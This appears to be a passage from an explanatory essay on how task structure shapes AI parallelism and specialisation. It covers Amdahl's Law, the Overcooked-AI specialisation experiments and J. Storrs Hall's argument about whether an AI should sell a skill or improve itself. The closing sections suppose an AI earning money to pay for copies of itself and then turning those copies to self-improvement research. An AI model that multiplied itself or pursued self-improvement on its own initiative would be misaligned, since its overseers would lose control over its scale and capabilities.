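speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a laboratory project would take one AI 100 weeks, including 20 weeks of growing cells for experiments that must be done in sequence. Ten copies of the AI could share the other 80 weeks of work and finish the project in 28 weeks, but even a million copies would need at least 20. Serial work is still a bottleneck, though it now comes from the task rather than from the mind doing it.

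### Two cooks in one kitchen

The structure of a task can also determine whether a team of AI systems should specialise. Ten copies of a translation program can translate ten times as many letters as one, although they all do the same job. This contradicts the claim in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Specialization* that a system whose parts have fixed and roughly equal capacity can increase its own capacity only by giving those parts specialised tasks.

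In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) try to predict when specialising is worthwhile. They contrast fast-food cooks, who can each grill and assemble burgers side by side, with the staff of a fine restaurant, where one chef makes sauces and another roasts. They hypothesise that specialists do better when something prevents the workers from all doing the whole task at once.

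To estimate this, they adapted Amdahl's Law. Let *f*ᵢ be the share of the total time that subtask *i* takes, and let *s*ᵢ be how much faster it gets when another worker joins in. The speed-up from having one more worker do the whole task is

*S* = 1 / Σᵢ (*f*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ).

For two workers, *s*ᵢ is 2 if both can do the subtask at once and 1 if only one can. Suppose two cooks spend half their time on steps that need a pot. With two pots, *S* is 2, so two generalists make soup twice as fast as one. With one pot, *S* is 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33. The lower *S* is, the more we expect the cooks to divide the work, for example by having one fetch ingredients while the other serves.

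The researchers tested this in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents make and deliver soup. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, without assigning roles, and compared their actions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 means the same mixture of actions and 1 means none in common. They counted a team as specialised if it scored at least 0.5.

The first experiment covered 3,200 kitchens with different layouts, equipment and recipes. The correlation between *S* and specialisation was −0.486, so agents tended to specialise less when they could work in parallel. Average specialisation was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two, and narrow passages also increased it. A statistical model based on *S* correctly classified 74.2 per cent of cases as specialist or generalist. About three quarters of the teams specialised, so predicting "specialist" every time would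 have done about as well, but the researchers had designed the model to give both types equal weight.

Agents also specialised more in larger kitchens, regardless of bottlenecks, so the second experiment used only kitchens of five squares by five. The correlation strengthened to −0.667, and the model classified 90.9 per cent of the test cases correctly. Only 58 per cent of teams specialised this time, so always predicting specialisation would have been much less accurate. Average specialisation was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. This is good evidence that shared equipment affects whether agents divide their work.

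In the third experiment, the researchers enlarged the kitchen without changing the best strategy. In one version, agents making three-onion soup could explore the extra space. Their average specialisation rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while their reward fell by half. Generalists would have done better, but the agents failed to learn to work that way. In another version, the area the agents could explore stayed the same. Mieczkowski and colleagues write that agents also specialised more in this version, but their detailed results do not support this. For the same soup, the correlation between kitchen size and specialisation was −0.04, although rewards still tended to fall.

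*A Normative Account of Specialization* (2025), a shorter report of the same work, suggests that agents may specialise because it reduces how much they have to learn. This explanation is close to the bottleneck argument, but here the demands of learning led agents to specialise when it was not the best strategy, so finding that most teams specialise does not show that they should.

The heuristic assumes that agents have equal abilities and can switch between subtasks without penalty, and it leaves out the overhead of coordinating. The experiments also mainly show which strategies agents learn, since the researchers did not assign some teams to specialise and others to generalise in the same kitchen. But the basic point does not depend on limits on what an agent can know. Two identical copies that had mastered every step would still get in each other's way at a single pot. Unlike people who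 know only one job, though, they could swap roles whenever the kitchen changed.

Dividing work between AI systems can also waste computation. Chatbot companies often use a separate small model to decide whether a question needs a web search or to write a title for the conversation. That model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. DeepSeek instead gives these jobs to its main model, which has already processed the text and can do some of them in parallel. This removes the need for a specialist model and lets the chatbot start its reply sooner.

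### Should an AI sell one skill or improve itself?

An AI could also specialise in order to trade. J. Storrs Hall argued this in 2009, in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, against the idea that a single AI might rapidly improve itself and overtake everyone else. He imagined an AI about as capable as one person and asked whether it should work on its own design or get a job.

Hall estimated that about 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to cognitive science. He assumed that together they improved AI by roughly 60 per cent a year, as fast as computer chips were improving. Each person's share is 0.002 per cent a year. An AI improving at that rate through its own research alone would take about 35,000 years to double its ability. Hall concluded that it would do far better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware each year.

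Hall argued that the point at which the AI would match the rest of the market, and could switch to self-improvement, keeps moving. As AI gets cheaper, more artificial minds will work on research everywhere, so the products for sale will improve faster too. By the time an AI gets better at designing chips, Intel will also have got better. He thought the conclusion would hold even if his estimate of the number of researchers was 100 times too high, in which case the lone AI would improve by 0.2 per cent a year.

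But if an AI can copy itself and each copy adds 0.00002 a year, 30,000 copies match the whole research community. Hall himself imagined the 30,000 researchers resigning and using their salaries to run 30,000 copies of an AI that could do their work. He calculated that with better chips and software, the copies would be doing the work of about 5 billion people after ten years. He called this an upper limit, and expected diminishing returns and shortages of particular components to slow the growth.

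Selling one skill could also pay for the copies. If each copy earns enough in a year to pay for nine more, one AI accountant becomes ten after a year, 100 after two and 30,000 after about four and a half. The copies could then switch from accounting to research on improving themselves, so trade could be a step towards self-improvement rather than an alternative to it.

This calculation is too generous, because 30,000 new accountants would lower the price of accounting, and competitors could copy their own systems. Hall's argument remains strong if many owners have similar AIs and sell their improvements to each other, but is much weaker if one owner has far more copies than anyone else or keeps its discoveries to itself. Some readers of the essay also objected that he treated an AI too much like a person, when it might calculate much faster, run on many machines and share data with other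 AIs.

Copying also changes what is worth trading. Copies that all have the same ten skills would have no reason to buy accounting or programming from each other. They would still need chips, electricity and laboratory equipment, which they could not get by copying software.
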